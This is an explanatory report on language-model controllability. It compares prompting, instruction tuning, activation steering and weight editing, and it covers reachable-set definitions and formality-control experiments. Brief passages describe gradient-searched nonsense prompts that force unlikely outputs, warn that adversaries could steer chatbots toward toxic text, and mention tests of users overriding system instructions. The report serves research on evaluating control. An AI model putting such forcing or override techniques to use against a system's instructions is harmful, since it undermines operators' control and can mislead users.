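# What "controllability" means for language models: prompting, instruction tuning, activation steering and weight editing compared

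## Where a language model can be changed, and what counts as control

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the beginning of a document or conversation, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure picks one. Without intervention, the model produces whatever its training made likely. Much research is about making it produce something else, such as a different tone, topic or fact.

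Researchers call language models "controllable", "steerable" or "editable" based on quite different tests. Some check whether a prompt can produce a given output. Others check whether training made a model follow instructions, whether changing its activations shifts its behaviour, or whether an engineer can rewrite one stored fact. A model can do well on one test and badly on another because each test intervenes on a different part of the model.

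### How a model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of the same name, whose parts are typical. The model's list holds roughly 250,000 tokens, and the model has 1.63 billion weights (also called parameters), the numbers that are set during training and determine every later calculation.

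The program first turns each token into a vector, which in CTRL is a list of 1,280 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in CTRL), each containing an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, but not later ones. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector they received, so changes accumulate from layer to layer. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. They depend on the text and exist only while the model runs, whereas the weights are the same for every text.

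From the last layer's vector at the final position, the model computes one score for each token in the list. The softmax function turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The number $T$, the temperature, sets how far the highest-scoring tokens dominate: a value near zero makes the top token almost certain, and a large value evens out the odds. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole process. If $x$ is the text supplied, $y$ the continuation and $\theta$ the weights, the probability of the full continuation is the product of the steps:

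$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model spreads probability over many possible answers to a question. Keskar and colleagues give the example of the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most probability on Canberra and a little on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so random sampling will sometimes return a wrong city even though the model ranks the right one first. Any claim that a model "now answers" a question in a certain way therefore depends on the sampling procedure too. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control, handles this by treating the model and its fixed sampling settings as one unit.

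Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model over existing text, checks how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Training CTRL used 140 gigabytes of text and took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. Running the model afterwards does not change the weights, but anyone who has them can resume training on other text, which is called fine-tuning.

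### Four places to intervene

Prompting replaces the input $x$ with another text $x'$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. The input is everything the model receives: the user's message, any standing instructions from the operator (the system prompt) and any worked examples. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, replacing $\theta$ with a new set $\theta'$ that may differ in every weight.

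Activation steering changes the model's activations and leaves the text and weights as they are. At a chosen layer, code replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$, the steering coefficient, sets its strength. Weight editing replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is zero almost everywhere and the editor computes the nonzero entries to alter one association. Some methods intervene later and control sampling by changing the token scores just before the program draws from them, as in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026).

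This division is fairly standard. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, lists steering alongside prompting, fine-tuning and model editing as the ways to control a model. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), another toolkit, sorts methods by where they act: input, structure, internal state or output. Its "structural" class covers any method that produces new weights, so it would include both broad instruction tuning and the edit of a single fact, which share the notation $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$. This report separates the two because they differ in purpose and in how much of the network they change.

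Location here means where someone intervenes, though the effects spread further. A prompt also changes the activations, because the model computes them from the text, and so does a change to the weights. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes how the influence of the prompt's tokens spreads up through the layers and reaches later positions through attention, whereas steering lets the experimenter choose the direction, strength, layer and position directly. All these mechanisms affect the distribution over outputs, and *RealControlBench* compares them there because that requires no shared description of the internals. The comparison covers only the inputs tested, so two interventions whose outputs match on one set of prompts may differ on the next.

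### Two examples and five questions

Suppose a company wants a model's answers to be more formal. Formality comes in degrees, so the company has to say how formal, and an intervention can deliver too little or too much. Calibration is how closely the amount delivered matches the amount requested.

Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer that the capital of France is Lyon. The falsehood is useful because a competent model already favours Paris, so if it answers "Lyon", the intervention very probably caused that answer. The degree of change matters less here than its reach. The researcher needs to check whether the model still answers "Lyon" when the question is reworded, and whether it still gives Rome as the capital of Italy.

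A user can ask for either result in a prompt. Weight editing suits the Lyon example, which involves changing one association, but it is much less clear which single association an editor would change to make every answer formal. Five questions help distinguish the methods: what someone changes, who has access to change it, when they change it, how long the change lasts, and what counts as success.

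| | What changes | Who can do it | When | How long it lasts | Usual test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | Anyone who can send text | At each use | While the text stays in the input | The output fits the request |
| Instruction tuning | Weights throughout the network | Whoever can train the model | Before use | Until someone retrains the model | The model does what new instructions ask |
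| Activation steering | Activations | Whoever can alter the running model | During a run | While the code keeps adding the vector | Behaviour shifts as intended and the text stays fluent |
| Weight editing | A few selected weights | Whoever holds the weights | Between runs | Until someone changes the weights again | The new fact holds across rewordings and other facts stay put |

Prompting requires only black-box access, which means sending text and reading replies. Steering and editing need white-box access, the ability to read and change activations or weights, so researchers mostly test them on open models that anyone can download.

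Methods of control also differ in how long their effects last. A user who writes "for this conversation, the capital of France is Lyon" may get Lyon for the rest of that conversation, but the next user, who starts a new conversation, gets Paris. After a successful weight edit, every user of that copy of the model gets Lyon, including those who never learn of the edit.

Published classifications tend to sort methods by one criterion and leave out others. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts them by whether they are applied during training or while the model runs. The second group includes both prompting and manipulating internal states, even though members of the public can write prompts but usually have no way to change a model's internal states.

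### From control codes to prompts

The vocabulary of control is older than the instruction-following chatbot and comes largely from research on controllable text generation. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) defines the aim of this research as generating text that both answers the prompt and satisfies a set of constraints, such as avoiding toxic language or using no more than five words.

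CTRL was an early large example. Keskar and colleagues put a control code at the start of each stretch of training text to label its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular internet forum. The model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text given its code. After training, a user could keep the same opening words and change the code. "A knife" led to a scene with a scream and a spider under the code Horror, and to a satisfied customer's rating of 4.0 under Reviews. The user controls the output through the input, but this works only because training tied each code to a kind of text.

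Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, objected that such codes have to be settled in advance and that the method means training a very large model. They left an existing model, the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, exactly as it was and attached a small attribute model to it. The attribute model estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a text $x$ has some attribute $a$. It could be a mere list of words on a topic, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters. Combining the two gives the distribution they wanted:

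$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

To draw from it, their program pauses at every token. It works out in which direction the stored activations $H$ would have to move to make the attribute more probable, and shifts them that way by an amount $\Delta H$:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

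Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how the program scales the step. After three to ten such steps, the model computes new probabilities from the shifted activations, and the program draws the next token. These steps alone soon produce text that scores well with the classifier but reads badly, so a further term pulls the result back towards the unmodified model. The strength of the attribute can be adjusted, and setting it to zero restores the original model. Dathathri and colleagues judged success by both attribute and fluency, using automatic measures and human raters.

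By the end of 2019, "controllable generation" already covered both a model with specially trained weights and a method that changed activations during generation. Instruction tuning then made plain prompting a serious alternative. Ashok and Póczos compared prompting an instruction-tuned model for a desired property with dedicated control methods, all of which reweighted token scores. Paid raters scored the outputs from 1 to 10. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, prompting for positive sentiment scored 8.11, while the two dedicated methods tried on that model scored 7.49 and 7.53. Prompting also scored higher for avoiding toxicity, at 7.86 against 7.48 for the better dedicated method, but that gap is smaller than the reported margin of 0.43. Prompting did less well on structural constraints such as an exact number of words.

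### A property of a model, or the success of a method

*Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) uses "controllability" even more broadly, for prompts, activation changes and weight edits alike. Its summary gives a single success rate, over 90%, for sentiment control and factual edits together, although success means producing text with the right tone in the first case and replacing a fact in the second. The experiments also used different models, GPT-2 for sentiment and GPT-J for facts, so the shared figure doesn't show that either model would do well at the other's task.

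A second ambiguity in the literature, harder to spot, is between a method's success and a model's property. "We controlled it" means that one intervention worked on one model for certain targets and prompts. Calling a model controllable describes the model itself, but the claim is incomplete unless it specifies which interventions are allowed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scores steering methods in its experiments, although its title is about models. Prompting did better overall than activation steering, which kept up on the coarsest targets but fell behind on finer ones. Someone who had tried only the steering vectors would have judged the same models less controllable.

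The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. One method that produces "Lyon" is enough to show that the answer is attainable from the prompts tested. Ten failed prompts don't show that the answer is unattainable, because an eleventh might work. That claim needs an argument that covers every allowed prompt.

Engineering standards also use "controllability" for a property, but their definition is rather undemanding. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) takes its definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms: a property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) adds that the system must present its state to the controller and must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A chatbot with a readable status display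 and a working stop button could meet both requirements, even if no one could get it to write a formal sentence. A model successfully edited to answer "Lyon" would fail the standard if it were then left running where no one could intervene.

Electropedia's *controllability* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, defines the term as control engineers use it. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from an initial state to a desired final state within a finite time, and globally controllable if this holds for every pair of states. This requires more than the ability to intervene, because it includes a desired final state, which the AI standard's definition does not. The counterpart for a language model is the reachable set, the outputs that some allowed intervention can produce from a given starting point.

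## Controllability as a property: which outputs can be reached

Applying control engineers' definition of controllability to a language model requires some choices, because the model's state is text, nearly all possible texts are gibberish, and the model usually samples its tokens at random. Researchers have made these choices differently since 2023, so their results don't all mean the same thing.

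### From some start, or from any start

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether someone who chooses the prompts can bring a chatbot to any state at all, including states its maker would rather avoid. Plain reachability is too easy a test for this. A model that samples gives every token some probability, so with enough luck it can produce any string from any beginning. Soatto and colleagues therefore add a threshold $\theta$ and count only the sentences that the model reaches with at least that probability:

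$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = \{\, y \in \mathcal{R} : P(y) \ge \theta \,\}$$

Under this definition, controllability means that $\theta$ is close to 1, which makes the output almost certain. The definition excludes gibberish but counts as "meaningful" any sentence that could be pieced together from stretches of text on the Internet, whether or not it is true.

They then define controllability in two ways. The first definition requires every meaningful sentence to have some opening from which the model almost surely produces it. The second, for conversations, requires that the user be able to bring about any desired final tokens from any state of the conversation, with a finite series of inputs. In the Lyon example, one well-chosen opening would satisfy the first definition. Under the second, the user must also be able to get the model to produce "Lyon" after ten pages of conversation about Paris.

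Soatto and colleagues prove that a chatbot meets the conversational definition if, with the rest of the context fixed, changing one particular token can produce every possible next token, each from exactly one choice. This is a rather strong condition, and they don't test whether trained models meet it. For meanings, as opposed to tokens, they postulate a similar property, so their conclusion that such bots are controllable depends on that postulate. They also warn that a skilled adversary could use the same control to steer a bot towards toxic output.

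### Searching for a prompt of ten tokens

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took a more experimental line and let the prompt be nonsense. They fix a starting text $x_0$, put a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens in front of it, and look at what the model produces next. The reachable set is

$$\mathcal{R}^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ leads the model from } x_0 \text{ to } y \,\}$$

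The user may not simply write the desired output into the text, and the model always takes its top-ranked token, so luck plays no part. Full controllability would mean reaching every possible token sequence from every possible starting text, which no experiment can check. Bhargava and colleagues propose a statistical version, $k$-$\epsilon$ controllability. It needs a dataset of starting texts paired with target outputs, and it holds if

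$$\Pr\left[\, y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0) \,\right] \le \epsilon$$

In words, prompts of up to $k$ tokens fail to reach at most a share $\epsilon$ of the targets.

The tests used passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The aim was to find a prompt that would make one given token come next. Prompts of four tokens or more were found with an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to choose which prompt tokens to swap. Finding a prompt this way requires white-box access to the model, but anyone can send the prompt afterwards.

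On 5,000 passages, prompts of at most ten tokens made Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b output the correct next token (the one that follows in Wikitext) over 97% of the time. This was the easiest test, since training already pushes a model towards the correct token. The search for a prompt succeeded at least 85% of the time when the targets were the model's own 75 top-ranked tokens, but only 46% of the time on Falcon-7b when the targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking. Even so, four or fewer prompt tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets reached, the original rank made little difference to the length of prompt needed.

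Since a failed search doesn't show that a target can't be reached, all these percentages are lower bounds. Still, the 46% fits poorly with the condition in Soatto and colleagues' proof, under which one freely chosen token would be enough to reach any target.

To show that something is out of reach, Bhargava and colleagues turned to mathematics and analysed a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted mixture of contributions from the prompt and from the text already there. Part of the existing text's contribution may point away from the desired output, and the prompt then has to cancel it. But each prompt token can contribute only so much. Let $\lVert Y_{x,\perp}^{\,i} \rVert$ be the size of the misdirected part at position $i$ when the layer sees the existing text alone. Then no prompt of $k$ tokens can reach the desired output if, at any position,

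$$\lVert Y_{x,\perp}^{\,i} \rVert > k\, b_i$$

The number $b_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and how large the prompt's vectors may be. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs when prompts are longer. A real model stacks dozens of such layers with feed-forward blocks in between, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to whole blocks as an open problem. For many outputs, the search finds no prompt that works and the theorem doesn't rule one out, so it remains unknown whether they can be reached.

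### States, inputs and a readout

A company that wants formal answers cares about the formality of whole replies in a conversation. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) built the definitions in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit that came mostly from Apple, for this kind of case. They describe a dialogue as a control system. The state $x_0$ is the opening text, and the later states $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the model's replies. The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the inputs the user is allowed to give. The model and its sampling settings turn the dialogue history and the inputs into the next reply. A readout $h$ turns each reply into a measurement, $y_t = h(x_t)$, such as its length or a formality score.

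The reachable set after $t$ turns is then a set of measurements:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

Any two texts that score 0.3 for formality count as the same output here. Reaching a given score is a far smaller problem than reaching a particular string of tokens, but the results depend on the scorer.

This set belongs to one opening. The controllable set contains only what the user can reach from all of them:

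$$\mathcal{C}_t = \bigcap_{x_0} \mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t)$$

Being able to reach an output from every starting point is a much stronger requirement than being able to reach it from one. If a prompt produces a very informal reply in a fresh conversation, that level of informality is reachable from that start, but this is no evidence that it is reachable in a conversation that began with a legal query. Controllability doesn't require one prompt that works for every opening, though. The user may need a different input for each, as long as one always exists.

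"Every start" is also a harsh standard, as an example from Cheng and colleagues illustrates. A conversation can begin with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user then asks for a sentence of 1 to 10 words. Suppose the model can produce lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, though not always the same three. If each length fails from a different opening, no opening reaches all four lengths, and the controllable set is empty even though every length works 75% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the $\alpha$-controllable set, which tolerates failure from a share $\alpha$ of starts:

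$$\mathcal{C}_t^{\alpha} = \{\, y : \mu(y) \ge 1 - \alpha \,\}$$

Here $\mu(y)$ is the share of starts from which $y$ is reachable. With $\alpha = 0.25$, all four lengths are in the set.

Scores on a continuous scale need one more adjustment. A model writes with a finite list of tokens, so its replies can take only certain scores, and there may be no reply that scores exactly one third. Cheng and colleagues accept any score within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the target and divide the scale into $N$ bins, which they call quantisation. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a formality scale from 0 to 1 has ten bins.

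### How many dialogues it takes

Nobody can try every input from every opening, so the toolkit samples both. For each of $k$ random openings (Bhargava and colleagues used $k$ for prompt length), it runs $m$ dialogues with randomly drawn inputs and records the measurements. It then keeps the values that appeared from all $k$ openings. Two theorems give the sample sizes, which depend on six settings.

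| Setting | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of bins | 10 |
| $p$ | How often randomly drawn inputs must hit a bin for it to count as reachable | 0.05 |
| $\delta_R$ | Accepted chance, for each start, of missing a reachable bin | 0.001 |
| $\alpha$ | Share of starts from which a value may be out of reach | 0.1 |
| $\epsilon$ | Limit on how much the final set may wrongly include | 0.05 |
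| $\delta_C$ | Accepted chance of exceeding that limit | 0.05 |

The number of dialogues per start must satisfy

$$m \ge \max\left( N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R / N)}{\log(1-p)} \right)$$

If a dialogue lands in a given bin with probability at least $p$, then $m$ dialogues all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta_R$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. With the values in the table, $\log(0.0001)/\log(0.95)$ is about 179.6, so each start needs 180 dialogues.

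For the number of starts the condition is

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\, \delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A value reachable from less than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of starts is not in the $\alpha$-controllable set. The probability that it is reachable from all $k$ random starts is below $(1-\alpha)^k$, so a test with enough starts will rarely include it by mistake. In the example, $\log(0.0025)/\log(0.9)$ is about 56.9, so the test needs 57 starts and $57 \times 180 = 10{,}260$ dialogues.

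The confidence in the final set combines both risks:

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.999^{57} \approx 0.90$$

The exponent explains the strict choice of $\delta_R$. If the sample for any one opening misses a bin, that bin drops out of the final set. A $\delta_R$ of 0.05 would require only 104 dialogues per opening, but the chance that all 57 samples are complete would be $0.95^{57}$, or about 5%. The joint confidence would also be about 5%.

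The software searches for the split between the two risks that requires the fewest samples. For the published experiments, Cheng and colleagues used 61 starts with 204 dialogues each, 12,444 in all, for an overall confidence of 95%. It is worth recalculating the sample size for any new test, because an appendix example with eight bins, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta_R = 0.05$ lists 2,204 samples, while the formula gives 5,073. The smaller figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.

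### The formality experiment

In the main test, language models had to write a story at a requested level of formality, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote the openings, which were ordinary conversation starters unrelated to formality. The request either stood alone or followed five example sentences labelled from 0% to 100% formal. A neural classifier scored the formality of each reply. If the score was off, the next message gave the requested and measured formality, stated whether the reply was too formal or too informal, and asked for another try. Each dialogue ran for up to five turns.

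Without examples, none of the three models tested became fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, with estimated controllable sets that covered the entire formality scale, while SmolLM3-3B's covered 57% of it. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples gave a larger controllable set than five turns of feedback without them. The reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

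Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09 across openings. Its transcripts suggest how. It tended to pick the example nearest to the requested level and change a few words. Asked for 25.65%, it extended the 25% example, a remark about being tired, into a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27%. After one correction it reached 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it started at 99.72%, never dropped below 99.6% in five attempts, and ended by repeating its second answer. (With a tolerance of 0.1, that still counts as a hit.)

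The replies often overshot the target, even though every correction contained both the target and the last score. Cheng and colleagues found this most visible in the two controllable models when they were given examples. A system can thus reach every value on a scale and still be unpleasant to use.

Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples, the controllable set kept growing up to the largest model. The fit between request and result improved mostly among the smaller models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random formality scores would miss by 0.33. (The paper's text gives five turns for this test, but the figure's caption gives one.)

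A model's good score on one attribute predicts little about its score on another. When the task was to write a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 100% to 7%, even with examples. SmolLM3-3B reached 18% and Gemma3-4B 61%. Calling Qwen3-4B either controllable or uncontrollable would misrepresent these experiments.

### Coverage and calibration

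These results use two measurements, coverage and calibration. Coverage is the share of the scale that lies in the estimated controllable set. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by whether higher requests give higher outputs (Spearman's $\rho$), whether the relation is a straight line (Pearson's $R$), and how far the output is from the request on average (the mean absolute error). High coverage means that each value has an input that produces it, and good calibration means that this input is simply a request for the value.

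Average error and coverage can rank the same writers differently. Imagine two writers who ignore the request. The first always writes at formality 0.5. Its average error is 0.25, the same as that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but with a tolerance of 0.1 it covers only a fifth of the scale. The second writes at random levels, so its average error is worse, at 0.33, but with enough samples it covers the whole scale. When a model samples its tokens at random, some of its coverage may therefore be due to chance. The main experiments avoid this by having models always choose the most probable token. Different outputs from the same opening must then come from different inputs, and someone who recorded which request led to which result could use the record to look up the request for a result they wanted.

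Both kinds of mismatch occur in the experiments. Cheng and colleagues also asked image generators for images with a given colour saturation. Two of the generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, reached the whole range, yet the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1. The main text calls saturation "not controllable", which is wrong for these two models by the paper's own definition. It is easy to slip back, as the paper does here, into the everyday meaning of control, which is getting what one asks for.

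The reverse case is SmolLM3-3B on the seemingly trivial task of producing an even or an odd number on request. Its average accuracy was nearly perfect, but it was not controllable because it failed from some of the openings. Testing across openings is designed to catch this kind of failure, which an average hides.

Calibration gets harder to define when a request involves several attributes. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, place texts in a space with one axis per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the requested result and $\hat z$ the result delivered. The total error is the distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$, and they split it into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

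$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change, and orthogonality measures side effects, which are changes the user didn't request. Suppose a text has formality 0.2 and length 0.5, and the user wants formality 0.6 at the same length. The model delivers formality 0.8 and length 0.65, so the total error is 0.25. Miscalibration is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, an overshoot by half the requested change. Orthogonality is about 0.24 because the text also grew longer, which a formality score alone would not show.

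Chang and colleagues assume that each requested combination is feasible and draw their goals evenly across the space, so that rare requests (more formal but shorter, say) count as much as common ones. Sampling evenly reveals regions where a model does badly, but reachability depends on whether some other prompt would have succeeded there, which this method doesn't test. Whether people find such prompts is a separate question for user studies such as *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025).

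### How far the guarantee goes

The theorems behind GenCtrl apply to any model and require no knowledge of its internals. However, each guarantee holds only for the inputs, openings and readout that the experimenter chose, and Cheng and colleagues state that it doesn't transfer when any of these changes.

The choice of inputs probably matters most. A value counts as reachable only if randomly drawn inputs produce it with probability at least $p$, and in the formality test every input came from one template with a number filled in. The strange ten-token prompts that Bhargava and colleagues searched for would practically never come up. A value missing from the reachable set is therefore one that this way of asking rarely produces. SmolLM3-3B failed with this template, these examples and this feedback, but it might do better with a different prompt.

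The conversation openings were deliberately harmless. Control might take more turns, or fail, when the opening works against the request. A neural network classifier measures the outputs, so "formality 0.3" means whatever it scores as 0.3.

The estimated set also tends to be too large. Each additional start can only remove values, so a set computed from 61 starts is, if anything, larger than the set reachable from every start. The tolerance around each output enlarges it further, so five replies at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 can cover the whole formality scale.

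The estimate can leave out members of the $\alpha$-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues say it never does. In the greetings example, that set has four lengths, but there can be no length common to all four openings. A formality level reachable from 95% of starts belongs to the set for $\alpha = 0.1$, yet it has only about a 4% chance of being reachable from all of 61 random starts. The full coverage of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B is therefore fairly strong evidence, given the tolerance. SmolLM3-3B's 57% is harder to interpret, because a few awkward openings could account for much of the gap.

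The number of dialogues required also limits the method. Two attributes with ten levels each make 100 combinations, and all of them can count as reachable only if $p$ is 0.01 or less, since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With $p$ at 0.01 and $\delta_R$ still at 0.001, each start needs 1,146 dialogues instead of 180. Cheng and colleagues recommend coarser categories in such cases, in the extreme just "safe" and "unsafe".

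Finally, the definitions allow any kind of input, so the set $\mathcal{U}$ could contain steering vectors as well as prompts. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), similarly brings prompt optimisation, model editing and changes to activations together under control theory. The experiments, however, used only prompts. Steering may put a model into internal states that no prompt produces, so a controllable set measured with prompts can't stand in for one measured with steering vectors, even for the same model and readout.

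## Prompting: control through the input text

A prompt acts through attention, without changing the model's weights. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones, so an added token can affect everything that comes after it.

### How added text reaches the output

In an attention block, fixed matrices of weights turn the vector $h_j$ at each position into three others, called the query, the key and the value:

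$$q_j = W_Q h_j, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

The value is what a position passes on. To decide how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the block compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. It does this for every position up to $i$ and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

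Here $d$ is the length of a key and $o_i$ is the result at position $i$. (A real block does this many times in parallel, with different matrices, and combines the results.)

A prompt adds new keys and values to the sum. Since the attention weights must still add up to 1, whatever goes to the prompt comes out of the share of the other text. If $w$ is the prompt's share, then

$$o_i = (1-w)\, o_i^{\text{text}} + w\, o_i^{\text{prompt}}$$

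A prompt can shift the numbers inside a model without changing its output, as a toy version of the Lyon example shows. Suppose the model answers Paris when a single number is below zero and Lyon when it is above. The question contributes −2 and a prompt stating that the capital is Lyon contributes +5, each weighted by its share of the attention. With 20% of the attention on the prompt, the total is $0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 5 = -0.6$, and the answer is still Paris. With 40%, it is $0.6 \times (-2) + 0.4 \times 5 = 0.8$, and the answer becomes Lyon.

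In a real model this happens in every layer. If the prompt came before the original text, the vectors of that text may also have changed from the second layer on. The last layer's vector at the final position then gives different token scores. Every token the model writes also joins the context, so once "Lyon" appears in a reply, the rest of the reply can draw on it.

### Instructions, worked examples and system prompts

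A prompt can describe the target in an instruction ("answer formally") or show it through worked examples. Examples help when the target is hard to put into words, such as a formality of 25%. In GenCtrl's formality test, five labelled sentences made two of the three models fully controllable. However, the model may also copy other content from the examples. The attention block processes both instructions and examples as tokens. Models act on an instruction, instead of continuing it with more instructions, mostly because of instruction tuning.

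The operator's system prompt comes before the user's messages and is set off by special markers. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, which the attention formula doesn't do by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate in tests where a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer. With such a model, an operator can get some results by prompting that a user can't, so a claim about prompting should include who wrote the prompt.

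A "soft prompt" is a series of vectors rather than text. A training program places these vectors in front of the vectors of the user's text and adjusts them until the model behaves as desired. If each vector has 1,280 numbers, as in CTRL, a soft prompt of twenty vectors has 25,600 adjustable numbers. The vectors need not match any of the model's tokens, so nobody can type them into a chat window or read what they mean. Using them requires white-box access, even though the model's weights don't change.

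### What prompting offers and where it falls short

Prompting's great advantage is that anyone can do it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* partly because users often lack the computing power or access to fine-tune a model or change its activations. Prompting is also easy to undo by deleting the prompt, although replies written under it stay in the conversation's context unless the user deletes them too.

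The main drawback of prompting is that its effect depends on the exact wording, in ways that are hard to predict. An extreme case is the nonsense prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found, some of which made a very unlikely token the most likely one. Ordinary rewording matters too. Chang and colleagues asked Llama3.1-8B to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal, and tried several phrasings of the same requests. Their standard prompt also told the model not to change anything else. When they replaced that line with concrete advice on how to make each change, the median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction to change nothing else seems to have kept the model from making the requested change strongly enough.

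The order of a prompt matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An instruction can affect the vectors the model computes for a long document only if it comes before the document. Similarly, the model processes each worked example in a list using the examples before it, so shuffling the list changes the calculation and sometimes the answer.

Prompts also give no precise control over strength. A user can write "slightly", "much" or even "25%", but nothing in the model ties these words to fixed amounts. Chang and colleagues used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier for changes in between. The model had no access to these cut-offs, so they sorted requests and results into the same three bands before calculating the 0.667 figure, to avoid penalising the model for the vagueness of the words.

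### Measuring the shift from a baseline

Miehling and colleagues built a test of prompt steerability around repetition, a crude way to make a message stronger. Their dataset contains first-person statements that each fit or contradict a trait such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. They put $k$ statements into the system prompt as principles that the model abides by, then show the model other statements about the same trait and ask whether it would say each one. Because some of these statements fit the trait and some contradict it, a tendency to say yes gives a model no advantage.

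The answers give a profile, which is a probability distribution for how often the model answers in line with the trait. An answer counts for more if the dataset's label for that statement is more certain: with label confidence $c$ it adds $2(c-0.5)$, which is zero for a label no better than a coin toss. Let $p$ be the profile without steering and $p_k^+$ the profile after $k$ statements in favour of the trait. Let $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ be the profiles of a model that always answers for the trait or always against it. The steerability index in the positive direction is

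$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+}, \hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+}, \hat p^{-})}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The index measures how far the prompt moved the model towards the trait, as a fraction of the whole scale, and is negative if the model moved away from it. A second index, $\gamma_k^-$, does the same for statements against the trait.

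With a single statement, Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved by an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. IBM's Granite-7b-lab moved by only 0.05 towards them and 0.16 away. The six models tested were generally easier to steer away from a trait than towards it, and Miehling and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a limit on steerability.

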